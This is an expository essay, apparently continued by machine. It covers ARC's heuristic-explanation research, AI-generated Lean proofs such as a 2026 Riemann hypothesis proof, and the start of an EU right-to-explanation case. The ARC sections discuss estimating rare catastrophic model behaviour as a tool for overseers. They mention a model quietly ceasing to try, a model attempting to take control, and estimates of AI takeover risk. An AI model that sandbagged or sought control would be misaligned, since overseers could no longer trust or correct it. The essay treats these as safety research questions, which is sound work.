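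The circuit has eight inputs, each TRUE or FALSE. An AND gate outputs TRUE if both its inputs are TRUE, an OR gate outputs TRUE if at least one is, and a NOT gate reverses its one input. Seven AND and OR gates form a tree that combines the eight inputs in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, until one value is left. A second tree of seven gates does the same with the same inputs, and a final gate combines the two results. Some connections have NOT gates on them. Apart from the tree shape, the arrangement looks random.

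The circuit outputs TRUE for all 2⁸ = 256 possible inputs. A trace of all 256 runs would list 3,840 outputs from the 15 AND and OR gates. It would prove that the circuit always outputs TRUE, but a reader could check every line without finding out why.

### From 256 bits to 23

In information theory, an event with probability *p* carries log₂(1/*p*) bits of surprise. A coin landing heads carries 1 bit, and ten heads in a row carry 10. ARC adds two amounts:

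total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise given the explanation

The first is roughly the number of yes-or-no facts about the circuit that had to turn out a certain way for the explanation to work. The second is how unlikely the circuit's behaviour still looks to someone who has the explanation. They correspond to the length of a proof and the looseness of its guarantee, but both are measured in bits, so they can be added.

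With no explanation, each of the 256 outputs could equally well have been TRUE or FALSE:

0 + 256 = 256 bits.

The simplest thing to notice is that the final gate is an OR. It could have been an AND, so this costs 1 bit. An OR gate outputs FALSE only when both its inputs are FALSE, which happens a quarter of the time if the inputs are random. Each TRUE is therefore less surprising than before:

1 + 256 × log₂(1/0.75) ≈ 1 + 106.25 = 107.25 bits.

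Someone who knew only this would still expect about 64 FALSE outputs, and there are none.

The NOT gates also follow a pattern. Every connection in the top tree has a counterpart in the bottom tree. Where the eight inputs enter, exactly one connection in each pair has a NOT gate, so the two trees start from opposite values. In every later pair, either both connections have a NOT gate or neither does.

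Whether the values stay opposite depends on the other gates. If one tree has an AND where the other has an OR, they do. If both have the same type, the two outputs agree about half the time, like unrelated coin tosses. Someone who hasn't looked at the gate types would consider these cases equally likely. The correlation between the trees therefore halves at each of the three layers of gates, from −1 (always opposite) to −0.5, −0.25 and finally −0.125. This makes it slightly less likely that both inputs to the final gate are FALSE:

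chance of TRUE = 1 − (1 − 0.125)/4 = 0.78125.

There are 8 + 4 + 2 + 1 = 15 pairs of connections, so the pattern costs 15 more bits:

16 + 256 × log₂(1/0.78125) ≈ 16 + 91.17 = 107.17 bits.

That is hardly an improvement. The pattern of NOT gates becomes useful only with one more observation, which is that wherever the top tree has an AND, the bottom tree has an OR, and vice versa. There are seven such pairs of gates, so this costs 7 bits. Because "not (A and B)" means the same as "(not A) or (not B)", a rule known as De Morgan's law, the values now stay opposite all the way through. The bottom tree is the exact negation of the top one, so one of them must be TRUE, and the final OR gate always outputs TRUE:

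23 + 0 = 23 bits.

A better explanation is unlikely to exist, because of how ARC made the circuit. Its researcher chose the top tree's gates at random, made a negated copy for the bottom tree and joined the two with an OR gate. If every gate had been chosen at random, the circuit would have fitted this pattern about once in 2²³ (8.4 million) attempts. In general, ARC suggests comparing the total surprise with how much selection went into producing the behaviour. If the two match, there is no reason to expect a better explanation.

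The benefit of an explanation depends on the size of the circuit. For this kind of circuit with *n* inputs, the full explanation takes 3*n* − 1 bits, and having no explanation takes 2ⁿ. With 16 inputs, that is 47 bits against 65,536. With two, it is 5 against 4, so by this measure the explanation doesn't help. Similarly, ARC considers a lookup table a good enough explanation of a network that has memorised facts if no other explanation takes fewer bits in total.

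This measure puts a number on something like Putnam's preference for general explanations, though the number depends on what people expected beforehand. If engineers ended nine out of ten such circuits with an OR gate, noticing that gate would add only 0.15 bits of surprise.

### Explanations that someone can overturn

Only the 23-bit explanation is a proof. ARC calls the two before it heuristic explanations. A heuristic explanation provides a best guess about a system, on the assumption that the system has no structure beyond what someone has pointed out. If someone points out more structure, the guess changes.

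ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) has a simple example:

(A and B) and (B and C).

If the inputs are random, each bracket is TRUE a quarter of the time. Someone who hasn't noticed that B appears in both brackets could reasonably treat them as unrelated and estimate a 1/4 × 1/4 = 1/16 chance that the whole expression is TRUE. With B shared, the expression is TRUE exactly when A, B and C all are, so the correct figure is 1/8.

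A proof can't be overturned like this, but it has to rule out every kind of structure that could make its conclusion false, which is often very hard. For example, cryptographic hash functions scramble data so thoroughly that their outputs look random. ARC wouldn't expect any explanation to do better than treating them as random, but it is very hard to prove that they have no hidden pattern.

ARC also wrote a heuristic explanation of the network that picks the largest of four numbers. It roughly followed the cubic proof, and its estimates were much closer to the network's true accuracy than the guarantees were. But a heuristic explanation can be badly wrong even if every statement in it is true. For example, the circuit's final gate is an OR, but someone who knew only that would estimate 64 FALSE outputs, when there are none.

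### Three one-in-a-million conditions

ARC wants to use these estimates to find out how often an AI model would do something catastrophic, including things it has never done in testing. Suppose that a program labels an output catastrophic only if three conditions all hold. Each holds for one input in a million, and the conditions are independent. Then:

10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻¹⁸.

Estimating this by running the model on random inputs would take roughly 10¹⁸ runs. Someone who understood the structure could estimate each condition separately with about a million runs, or three million in total.

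The estimate depends heavily on the conditions being independent. If they had a common cause and always occurred together, the true chance would be one in a million, a trillion times higher. Measuring each condition separately wouldn't reveal this, so the person making the estimate needs a good reason, based on the model's internals, to think the conditions are unrelated.

ARC calls estimates that reason from a system's structure "mechanistic". It has no formal definition of the word, but Michael Winer's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026) gives a rule of thumb: never assume that behaviour nobody has seen resembles behaviour somebody has seen. Suppose that a computer runs the eight-input circuit on 100 random inputs and gets TRUE every time. Sampling suggests that the circuit always outputs TRUE. A mechanistic estimate by someone who knows only about the final OR gate would count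 the 100 known results and expect 75% of the other 156 to be TRUE:

(100 + 0.75 × 156) ÷ 256 ≈ 85%.

Sampling gives the right answer for this circuit, so excluding samples from the mechanistic estimate can seem unreasonable. ARC excludes them because training rewards a model for looking good on the examples its developers check, and a model could behave well on all of those and badly elsewhere. Winer is willing to use samples to learn about the outside world, such as how often people ask for help with homework, because nobody has optimised the world to fool the person measuring it.

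ARC conjectures that, with the right explanation, a mechanistic estimate needn't be worse than sampling. It calls this the matching sampling principle. Let *M* be a type of network with weights *θ*, *x* a random input, *c* a randomly chosen question about the network, *π* an explanation (not the number), and *ε* the error allowed. According to ARC, for every type of network there is an estimating program *G*, and for every choice of weights there is an explanation *π* roughly no longer than the list of weights, such that:

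- *G* takes about as long as running the network 1/*ε*² times, or less.
- *G* is at least as accurate as sampling, on average over *c*: avg_c [(*G*(*θ*, *π*, *c*, *ε*) − avg_x *M*(*θ*, *c*, *x*))²] ≤ *ε*² × avg_c [var_x *M*(*θ*, *c*, *x*)].
- *G* is mechanistic.

Here "avg" means average and "var" means variance. The right-hand side is the expected squared error from averaging 1/*ε*² random runs, so *ε* = 0.01 corresponds to 10,000 runs. The formula includes a question *c* because, if there were only one question, the explanation could contain the answer.

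ARC aims only to match sampling because some facts are due to chance. A circuit might depend on only ten of its inputs and output TRUE for 49% of their 1,024 combinations, for no particular reason. An explanation can include which ten inputs matter, but finding the percentage still requires counting the combinations that give TRUE. ARC hopes that a method that does at least as well as sampling in every case will do far better on trained networks, because they have a lot of structure.

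### An explanation that nobody reads

People can read the explanation of the logic circuit in a minute, but ARC doesn't expect the same of explanations for neural networks. It says that such an explanation may be as large as the network and as incomprehensible to people, and that only an algorithm needs to use it. ARC's earlier post *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* calls finding an explanation that people can understand "a significantly higher bar" than finding any explanation at all.

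In the comments on *Returning to ARC* (2026), Paul Christiano, who returned to lead ARC that year, uses a chess-playing model to illustrate what an overseer would get from the system. The system would never report that the model had stopped trying to win, but its estimate of the model's chance of winning a particular game would be lower when the model wasn't trying. Similarly, an overseer could ask how likely an investigation of some incident was to find something horribly wrong, and the estimate should jump if the model had started trying to take control.

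Such an estimate would answer an important part of the behaviour question, namely how often something happens, even on inputs nobody has tried. It wouldn't give the overseer a reason they could follow, so they would have to rely on the estimating program and whatever produced the explanation.

The owner of an operating system can run a stranger's packet filter because a small checker rejects any invalid proof. ARC would have less assurance, because it doesn't require its estimating program to check that an explanation is accurate. It plans to have a second program build the explanation while the network trains, and wants a guarantee that the resulting estimates are accurate on average over the randomness in training. ARC considered requiring explanations that the estimator could verify, but that would allow extra running time in proportion to the size of the network. For a model with trillions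 of weights, the estimator could be trillions of times slower.

Overseers could test the estimates for common events by comparing them with samples. They couldn't do this for a one-in-10¹⁸ event, the kind for which they would most need the estimates. For such events, they would have to trust the theory, or the method's record on events common enough to check.

Someone also has to choose the question. Christiano points out that asking what an investigation would find doesn't help if the model takes control in a way no investigation would detect. He thinks good answers to such questions would still achieve most of what ARC wants.

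### Does every coincidence have a reason?

All this assumes there is structure to point out. ARC's *A computational no-coincidence principle* (2025) takes the idea from the mathematician Timothy Gowers, who asked why mathematicians feel confident about some statements they haven't proved, such as that every digit appears equally often in pi. If 11% of the digits were 3s, mathematicians would expect an explanation. Gowers's no-coincidence principle is that whenever an apparently outrageous coincidence happens in mathematics, there is a reason for it, though the reason need not be a proof.

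ARC turned this into a precise conjecture about reversible circuits, which never give the same output for two different inputs. Let *C* be a reversible circuit with 3*n* input bits and 3*n* output bits. *C* has property *P* if no input ending in *n* zeros gives an output ending in *n* zeros.

That would be an outrageous coincidence in a circuit that shuffled its inputs at random. There are 2²ⁿ inputs ending in *n* zeros, and each has a chance of 2⁻ⁿ of giving an output that also ends in *n* zeros. Treating these chances as independent gives:

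chance of *P* ≈ (1 − 2⁻ⁿ)^(2²ⁿ) ≈ e^(−2ⁿ).

The first formula gives a probability of about one in 15 million for *n* = 4 and one in 10⁴⁴⁵ for *n* = 10. Yet some circuits have the property for an obvious reason. For example, a circuit that flips every digit turns zeros at the end into ones.

The conjecture is that there is a program *V*, called a verifier, that reads a circuit *C* and an explanation *π* and runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the circuit's size. It satisfies two conditions:

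- For every *C* with property *P*, there is a *π* of polynomial length such that *V*(*C*, *π*) = 1.
- For 99% of random reversible circuits *C*, there is no such *π*.

The 99% allows *V* to be wrong about a few circuits, which makes the conjecture much weaker. If *V* had to reject every circuit without property *P*, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP, which most computer scientists doubt. A yes-or-no problem is in NP if every "yes" has a certificate that a program can check in polynomial time, and in coNP if every "no" has one. Deciding whether a circuit has property *P* is a coNP problem, since an input that breaks the rule is a certificate for "no".

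It also means that an accepted explanation doesn't guarantee that the circuit has property *P*. Suppose a circuit leaves the first *n* digits unchanged and thoroughly scrambles the rest. The same kind of calculation gives it a chance of about 1/e, or 37%, of having the property. *V* would have to accept this description because some circuits that fit it have the property, though most don't.

ARC's first version of the conjecture used the property from the eight-input example, always outputting TRUE. It failed partly because a verifier could ignore the explanation and just run the circuit on a few random inputs. For property *P*, sampling may never find an exception even when one exists.

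Some facts, however, may have no short explanation. Some true mathematical statements have only extremely long proofs. Many simple programs run for a while and then stop, and running them may be the quickest way to find out when. These examples don't refute the conjecture, because a reason can be shorter than a proof, and a program that stops after exactly 100 steps isn't an outrageous coincidence. Among a thousand programs that each had a 1% chance of doing so, about ten would. Property *P* is different, because its probability falls so much faster than the number of reasonably small circuits grows that chance alone shouldn't produce any examples once *n* is large.

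This is a decent argument that there is always a reason, but a weaker argument that the reason is always short. ARC argues that an object containing far more structure than its own size would be a further outrageous coincidence, but this relies on the principle it is meant to support. ARC thinks the conjecture, if true, probably can't be proved from the standard axioms of mathematics, because nobody could rule out that some circuit has the property by luck. If the conjecture is false, ARC might stop believing that neural networks are explainable in its sense and change direction. Dunbar and Aaronson (2025), in *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, suggest certain wide neural networks as another setting for the conjecture, because their outputs are nearly independent.

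### Beating sampling on random networks

In May 2026, ARC published its first strong result about neural networks in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues studied multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which are plain networks without attention. They gave each network random weights and estimated its average output over random inputs drawn from a bell curve, without running it on any input.

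The program passes a statistical description from layer to layer. For example, if the inputs to a unit follow a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of 1, and the unit replaces negative numbers with zero, its average output is about 0.4, which can be calculated without drawing samples. The program tracks the values' averages, their spread and how they vary together. For more accuracy, it also tracks higher-order statistics, called cumulants, that describe how the values depart from a bell curve.

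If the number of layers is fixed and the network is wide enough, the best version reaches the same accuracy as sampling in less time, by a factor equal to the network's width. The proof requires the allowed error to be small enough, and it doesn't cover the usual kind of network, which the experiments used. In those experiments, with networks 256 units wide, the best versions beat sampling by a factor of around 1,000 with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 with four. With eight hidden layers, the most detailed version did worse than sampling.

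The advantage was larger for rare events. With 5,695 samples, sampling does worse than guessing zero for events rarer than one in 5,695. With a similar amount of computing, the new method's typical error stayed below 30% for events about a hundred times rarer.

These comparisons count arithmetic operations. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* says that the programs often take more wall-clock time than sampling, because nobody has seriously tried to make them run fast. ARC has since announced a public contest to improve the estimates for random networks, with at least $100,000 in prizes.

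Random networks are the easy case because training hasn't given them any structure, so the program can work without an explanation. In a trained network, a few high-order patterns can matter a great deal, and the program would need an explanation that identifies which ones to track. ARC compares its result to part of the first step in a proof by induction. The next step would be a way to update the explanation each time training changes the weights.

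### Ten weights, 32 weights and 432

ARC's *AlgZoo* (2026) shows how far this is from working on trained networks. It is a collection of networks with 8 to 1,408 weights, trained on simple tasks such as finding the position of the second-largest number in a list. ARC considers a network fully understood when the total surprise of its explanation is as low as the number of bits of selection training put into the network.

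One network has 10 weights, reads two numbers and makes about one mistake in 13,000. ARC's researchers explained it at a cost of about 40 bits:

- 14 bits for the signs of the weights and the rough sizes of four of them;
- 4 bits for which of two quantities is larger in each of four cases;
- 22 bits for two near-equalities, each accurate to about one part in 2,048.

They think this plausibly matches the amount of selection in training, which probably had to produce the near-equalities. They believe they more or less understand a 32-weight network too.

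The researchers could not fully explain a network of 432 weights that reads ten numbers and is right 95.3% of the time. They did find, for example, a unit that approximately tracks the largest number before the latest one, and they used what they had learned to design a larger network by hand that is 99% accurate. But most of the trained network's other units have denser connections, and they couldn't turn their partial account into an estimate of the network's accuracy that competes with sampling. Kimi K3 has about 6.5 billion times as many weights as the trained network.

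A finished network may also hide its structure. Most cryptographers believe it is possible to scramble a program so that nobody can feasibly learn anything from its code except what it outputs. Winer says that if someone could scramble a network's weights this way, studying the finished network would be hopeless in the worst case. A complete trace would then not help anyone find the algorithm. This is one reason ARC wants to follow training and record each piece of structure as it appears.

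### Christiano's two bets

Christiano says the programme rests on two bets. The first is that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation, which he considers very likely. Mathematicians and physicists have nearly always explained surprising results eventually, and he sees neural networks as more complex but not different in kind.

The second bet is that finding an explanation is not much harder than finding the phenomenon. ARC hopes that a search like the one training uses to find a network's weights can also find the explanations. Christiano puts the chance of this at less than 50-50. If the first bet is right and the second is wrong, everything a model does would have an explanation, but there would be no practical way to find it.

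He gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its work obsolete. He considers the work worthwhile partly because he sees a 20–30% chance that existing methods of keeping AI under control will break down before then. Including smaller benefits, he estimates that a few years of ARC's work might reduce the risk of an AI takeover from, say, 20% to 19.6%. If the approach is going to fail, he thinks there is a significant chance of finding out within 6 to 12 months.

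Christiano says that nobody can yet explain even the simplest trained networks by ARC's standard, and that explaining the AlgZoo models would be "a huge milestone". Winer says that ARC doesn't fully understand a single non-trivial case of finding structure and using it to improve an estimate, and that continued failure would be "a huge red flag".

ARC has barely started on some other problems. The experiments with random networks used inputs from a known formula, but nobody has a formula for what people will type into a chatbot. ARC also wants to detect when a model gets a good result for the wrong reasons, which would bring its work closer to the correctness question. According to Winer, nobody has yet stated that goal as a well-defined mathematical conjecture.

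## Computer-checked mathematical proofs and the question of why a theorem holds

Correctness should be easiest to settle in mathematics, where a sound proof establishes that a theorem is true. But mathematicians have long complained that some proofs don't show them why a theorem holds. In 2026, AI systems began producing proofs faster than people could read them, including a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that nobody has read in full.

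### Two ways to add 1, 2, 3 and 4

The first *n* whole numbers add up to *n*(*n* + 1)/2. For *n* = 4, that is 4 × 5 ÷ 2 = 10. One way to prove the formula is by induction, which means checking the smallest case and showing that each case implies the next.

For *n* = 1, the formula gives 1, which is correct. Now suppose it is correct for some number *n*. The next sum is bigger by *n* + 1, and so is the formula's result:

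*n*(*n* + 1)/2 + (*n* + 1) = (*n* + 1)(*n* + 2)/2.

The formula is therefore correct for 2, and so for 3, 4 and every number after that. The sums for *n* = 1 to 4 are 1, 3, 6 and 10.

Another proof pairs the terms by writing the sum forwards and then backwards:

1 + 2 + 3 + 4

4 + 3 + 2 + 1

Each of the four columns adds up to 5, so the two rows together add up to 20 and one row adds up to 10. For any *n*, there are *n* columns that each add up to *n* + 1, so one row adds up to *n*(*n* + 1)/2.

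Both proofs are sound, but many people feel that only the pairing shows why the formula is true. The philosopher Mark Steiner tried to define the difference in *Mathematical Explanation* (1978). In his view, an explanatory proof depends on a characteristic property of something in the theorem, and changing that property while keeping the idea of the proof gives a new theorem. The pairing depends on the numbers rising in equal steps, so it also works for 3 + 7 + 11 + 15, where each column adds up to 18 and the sum is 4 × 18 ÷ 2 = 36. It fails for the squares 1 + 4 + 9 + 16, because the columns add up to 17, 13, 13 and 17. Induction can prove the formula for the sum of squares, *n*(*n* + 1)(2*n* + 1)/6, but somebody has to supply the formula first.

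The philosopher Marc Lange argued in 2009 that proofs by induction generally don't explain why their theorems hold. The usual proof starts at *n* = 1, but someone could start at *n* = 4 and work outwards, adding the next number to go up and subtracting the last one to go down. If the usual proof explained the formula, its truth for 1 would help explain its truth for 4. The rearranged proof would then make its truth for 4 help explain its truth for 1, and Lange thought explanations can't be circular. A defender of induction could reply that 1 is a special starting point, because people build up the whole numbers from it by adding 1.

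Whatever the reader's background, the pairing produces the formula without anyone having to guess it, and it extends to sums such as 3 + 7 + 11 + 15. A more general objection is that the difference between the two proofs lies in the reader, which may well be right about what feels illuminating. A programmer who thinks of the sum as a running total may find the induction illuminating, since the total and the formula both grow by *n* + 1 at each step.

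### The four colour theorem

The first big argument about computers and proof was about the four colour theorem, which says that four colours are enough to colour any map so that countries sharing a border have different colours. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken, with help from John Koch, proved it in 1976 using a computer.

Their proof supposes that some maps need a fifth colour and considers the smallest of them. If this map contained a country with only three neighbours, removing that country would leave a smaller map, which could be coloured with four colours. The three neighbours would use at most three of those colours, so the missing country could be put back in a colour they don't use. The whole map would then need only four colours, which contradicts the assumption, so the smallest exception can't contain such a country.

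Appel and Haken showed that the smallest exception would have to contain at least one of 1,482 arrangements of countries. Their computer then ruled out each arrangement, often by a much more complicated version of the same argument. *Explanation* (2023) accepts that this long case check proves the result but says the check doesn't seem to explain it. The paper contrasts this with the proof that the perpendicular bisectors of a triangle's three sides meet at one point. A side's perpendicular bisector contains exactly the points that are equally far from the side's two ends. The point where two bisectors meet is therefore equally far from all three corners, which puts it on the third bisector too.

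The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko objected in 1979 that no one had surveyed, or could survey, all of Appel and Haken's proof. He imagined Martian mathematicians with a brilliant colleague called Simon, who starts announcing theorems, saying he has checked each proof but it is too long to write out. If the Martians accept "Simon says" as a proof, they have changed what they mean by "proof". Tymoczko thought mathematicians who relied on the computer had done something similar. They had good grounds for believing the theorem, but those grounds were partly experimental.

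In 2005, Georges Gonthier and Benjamin Werner answered much of the worry about reliability by completing a proof of the four colour theorem in the proof assistant Coq, now called Rocq. The proof covered both the human argument and the case check, with every step written out so that anyone who doubted it could have it checked. It still has hundreds of cases, though, and reading them doesn't give people a better idea of why four colours are enough.

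The mathematician William Thurston argued in *On proof and progress in mathematics* (1994) that the controversy had little to do with doubts about the theorem or its proof, and instead reflected "a continuing desire for human understanding of a proof". Thurston had a stake in the matter, though people often quote the essay as a neutral account of what mathematicians want. According to *Mathematical Illustration* (2026), he was answering a paper in which Arthur Jaffe and Frank Quinn had criticised him for announcing a grand insight without ever fully publishing the proof. Jaffe and Quinn replied, in *Response to comments on "Theoretical mathematics"*, that understanding comes on many levels. They said that informal channels might be enough for a mathematician of Thurston's extraordinary power, but that he should be careful about assuming that others need no more than he does.

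A satisfying proof of the four colour theorem may not exist. *Coloring graphs using topology* (2014) collects reactions to the computer-assisted proof, including Paul Erdős's remark that he would be much happier with a computer-free one but that "beggars cannot be choosers". It also quotes Ian Stewart's warning that it is probably naive to expect every provable theorem to have an intellectually satisfying proof. ARC's no-coincidence principle gives more reason for hope, but it doesn't guarantee a reason that people would find satisfying.

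### What "checked in Lean" settles

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers written by an AI model. About 45% came with code in the proof language Lean, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about computer-checked mathematics. OpenAI later withdrew three papers because of a sign error, and none of the three had Lean code.

The post lists questions to ask before relying on such code, beginning with whether the formal statement matches the one in the paper. Fermat's Last Theorem, for example, is that no positive whole numbers satisfy *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ* when *n* is 3 or more. If a programmer writes this in Lean as a claim about "natural numbers", the claim is false, because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

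That mistake would do little harm, because nobody could prove the false version. A mistake that made a theorem easier would be more dangerous, since Lean could then accept a valid proof of the wrong statement. The code can also prove a different theorem. For about 38 of the 290 OpenAI theorems with Lean code, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper is about Lech's conjecture, a question in algebra that had been open since 1960, but its code covers only a corollary, and OpenAI hadn't claimed that it covered more.

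Reading the statement can be hard. The company Axiom has a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a complete list of the building blocks of a large family of algebraic objects. The statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and the post's author hadn't met anyone who claimed to have checked all the important ones. That Axiom's system proved the statement is the best evidence that it is right, presumably because a wrong entry in the list would probably have made the theorem false.

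The invariant subspace problem shows how much can depend on one word, in this case "closed". An operator is a rule that moves the points of a space while keeping straight lines straight and leaving the centre fixed. Rotating ordinary space about a vertical axis leaves the axis where it is and turns the horizontal plane within itself, so the axis and the plane are invariant subspaces. Hilbert space is an infinite-dimensional version of ordinary space. The problem asks whether every operator on Hilbert space that stretches distances by at most some fixed factor has a closed invariant subspace other than the centre alone and the whole space. A subspace is closed if it includes every point its members get arbitrarily close to.

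In December 2026, Claude proved that the answer to the invariant subspace problem is no by constructing an operator without a nontrivial invariant subspace. Antipov (2026) summed up the result in the headline *5 страниц против столетия исследований* ("5 pages against a century of research"). In *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026), Go Check Yourself describes an independent check of the Lean proof, which three different checking programs accepted. The auditors also confirmed that the statement concerns Hilbert space, not the broader class of Banach spaces, where mathematicians had found such operators in the 1980s.

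The auditors then deleted the condition that the subspace must be closed, and Lean rejected the proof of the altered statement. The theorem is false without that condition, because applying the operator any number of times to a single point and combining the results gives a smaller invariant subspace that need not be closed.

Two papers from 2023 had given the opposite answer for Hilbert space. Claude's counterexample shows that both contain a mistake, but not where. To find the mistakes, a reader still has to go through the papers.

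The largest test so far is the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old question about how the prime numbers are spread out. The hypothesis is that, apart from some trivial exceptions, every complex number at which the zeta function equals zero has a real part of 1/2. On 20 November 2026, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof, found with Claude, consisting of 17 million lines of Lean.

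The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it a day later after four checks:

1. The formal statement is correct. It was already part of Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, and experts had vetted it.
2. The code compiles, as dozens of people confirmed.
3. The code proves that statement, according to two independent comparison tools.
4. The proof is valid, according to several checking programs.

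Sutherland (2026) records in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that one independent checker accepted the full exported proof in less than 28 minutes. Lean's users run several checkers in the hope that a bug in one won't be in another, as Breitner (2026) explains in *Riemann con leche*. Someone who only wants to know whether the Riemann hypothesis is true can stop there, without reading any of the 17 million lines.

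### Which of the new proofs people understand

Alpöge also tried to produce a version that people could read. Romero (2026), in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, reports that it passed 250,000 pages and that Alpöge called it an "unreadable travesty of slop". McBurnett (2026), in *After the heroes*, quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard as saying in late November that "we don't even know why the theorem is true".

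On the day of the announcement, *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Tao, 2026) ranked three new results by how well people had "digested" them. All three had Lean proofs made with a lot of help from AI.

- The best digested was a proof that a certain model of fluid flow, the Euler equations, can break down in finite time. It came with a paper that people could read.
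- Next was a similar result for the Navier–Stokes equations, which also include friction. People could follow the general strategy, but the paper needed rewriting.
- Last was the Riemann proof, which existed only in Lean. Tao's first impression was that it used the full power of several advanced areas of modern number theory.

A very long proof can still be understandable. Earlier in 2026, Claude wrote a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that is about 13 million lines long, not much shorter than the Riemann proof. Anthropic says it follows the argument Andrew Wiles and Richard Taylor completed in the 1990s. Mathematicians can therefore explain its plan, which is to show that a counterexample would produce a curve with impossible properties. The Riemann proof lacks a similar account of its key ideas.

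The Riemann hypothesis also has an account of the opposite kind, with a readable idea but no machine check. The Chinese news report *黎曼猜想一夜被“证明”两次，人类和AI都没赢* (凤凰网, 2026) describes a 940-page manuscript by Alessandro Maria Masullo, who had worked on it for 12 years without AI. His colleagues had planned another year of polishing and expert review, but they released it within hours of Alpöge's announcement. The report summarises the decisive step in a few sentences. Masullo measures functions so coarsely that only zeros in a narrow band around 1/2 affect his calculation, and then he makes the band as narrow as he likes. This step may be the kind of explanation that people want, but it explains nothing if it has a gap.

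People have had more success with the "quasi-Riemann hypothesis", which OpenAI's October release had proved. This weaker statement requires only that the zeros' real parts stay below some fixed number less than 1. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reports that the proof needed no new concepts, contrary to long-standing expectations. Alexander Dunn, whose techniques the proof uses, called it "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas". The November proof establishes a stronger theorem, but someone who wants to know what keeps the zeros away from 1 will probably learn more from the October one.

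The same release included a separate proof that "Landau–Siegel zeros" don't exist. These would be zeros extremely close to 1 in functions related to the zeta function. The quasi-Riemann result already ruled them out, so nobody needed another proof to know the answer. Yet Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* describes mathematicians posting simpler and simpler versions. Ben Green used conversations with an OpenAI model to obtain one that Tao called particularly elegant, and said that he claimed no human originality. Kevin Barreto, an undergraduate, shortened the proof to three pages, which he said was a consequence of trying to use more elementary methods.

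The invariant subspace counterexample also became readable quickly, since it started as a five-page paper and Cătălin Badea soon published a step-by-step account of the construction. But a paper in ordinary mathematical English can be nearly as hard to use as code. According to Quanta Magazine, Alpöge wrote a nearly 100-page paper with Claude on whether a six-dimensional sphere can have a certain geometric structure, and the geometer Mohammed Abouzaid found it "so poorly written" that he complained. In *oai-math-revised*, Nellore, Schmitt and colleagues (2026) invited mathematicians to help rewrite OpenAI's papers, which they said could be hard to understand and missing citations.

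### What an explanation adds to a checked proof

In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, De Toffoli and Duede argue that a proof should be something people can understand and share. For most of history, people had to grasp the ideas that make a theorem true in order to prove it. Someone who followed the proof then had a reason to believe the theorem without taking anyone else's word for it. A program can check a formal proof without anybody understanding it, so De Toffoli and Duede think mathematicians should reconsider whether formal proofs are the ideal.

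This is a good argument about what mathematicians should want, but it gives little reason to doubt the result. They acknowledge that ordinary proofs often have gaps and small mistakes, and that in practice mathematicians trust each other's work. The Martians had to take Simon's word, whereas anyone with a large enough computer can run the Riemann proof through a checker, or write a new checker.

Knowing that a theorem is true is also useful without knowing why. Mathematicians had proved many results by assuming the Riemann hypothesis, and those results now hold without that assumption. Maksym Radziwiłł told Quanta that the vast majority of them already followed from the quasi-Riemann hypothesis. The results don't depend on why either hypothesis is true.

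An explanation helps more when a reader wants to go beyond the theorem. Someone who knows only the formula for 1 + 2 + … + *n* can apply it to any *n*, while someone who understands the pairing behind it can also find a formula for sums like 3 + 7 + 11 + 15. For the same reason, Huiberts (2026) says in *This is normal bad work* that anyone who proves a theorem has a duty to explain which steps needed new ideas and which were already well known. Other mathematicians need that information to decide what to try on their own problems. A checker doesn't supply it, because it treats routine and new steps alike.

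One test of understanding, from a Fortune interview (2026), is whether someone could regenerate the result from the idea. The pairing argument easily passes this test, since "write it backwards underneath" is enough to recover both the formula and its proof. Nobody can yet do this for the Riemann proof. In *An experimental AI-math challenge*, Tao (2026) proposed exploring the arguments against Landau–Siegel zeros by applying them to the tenth discriminant problem, an older and closely connected question. He presented this as a use of AI that would add to human understanding instead of replacing it.

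McBurnett quotes a lecture in which Tao said that mathematicians should give less credit for being first to prove something and more for digesting proofs. Tao said the most valuable part is finding a theorem's "right proof rather than its first proof". Mathematicians at Axiom already write an explanation to go with each proof the company's system produces, according to Axios' *AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals* (2026). In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (2026), Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues think that a well-coordinated effort to put mathematics into formal languages could greatly expand discovery, but that a rushed one would probably do lasting damage.

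AI systems may do much of the explaining too. Bryce Kerr, who produced one of the simpler Landau–Siegel proofs, told Quanta that he generally doesn't read AI papers directly. He asks an AI model for the new ideas or the big picture, tries to fill in the details himself, and goes back with questions when he gets stuck. The model's summary might be plausible but wrong, though Kerr has a good chance of noticing the error when he tries to fill in the details. The summary might also have little to do with how an AI system found the proof, but that wouldn't be a problem for his purposes.

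## People given explanations: a refused phone contract and experiments with AI advice

Kerr can catch a bad summary of a proof because he knows enough mathematics to rebuild the proof. Most people who receive an explanation of a computer's decision can't check it this way. People in the European Union sometimes have a legal right to such an explanation, and in February 2025 the EU's highest court decided what it must contain.

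In 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, a case that began when a mobile phone company refused a customer, known as CK, a contract costing €10 a month. An automated assessment by the credit-rating firm Dun & Bradstreet had found that she wasn't creditworthy enough. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions.

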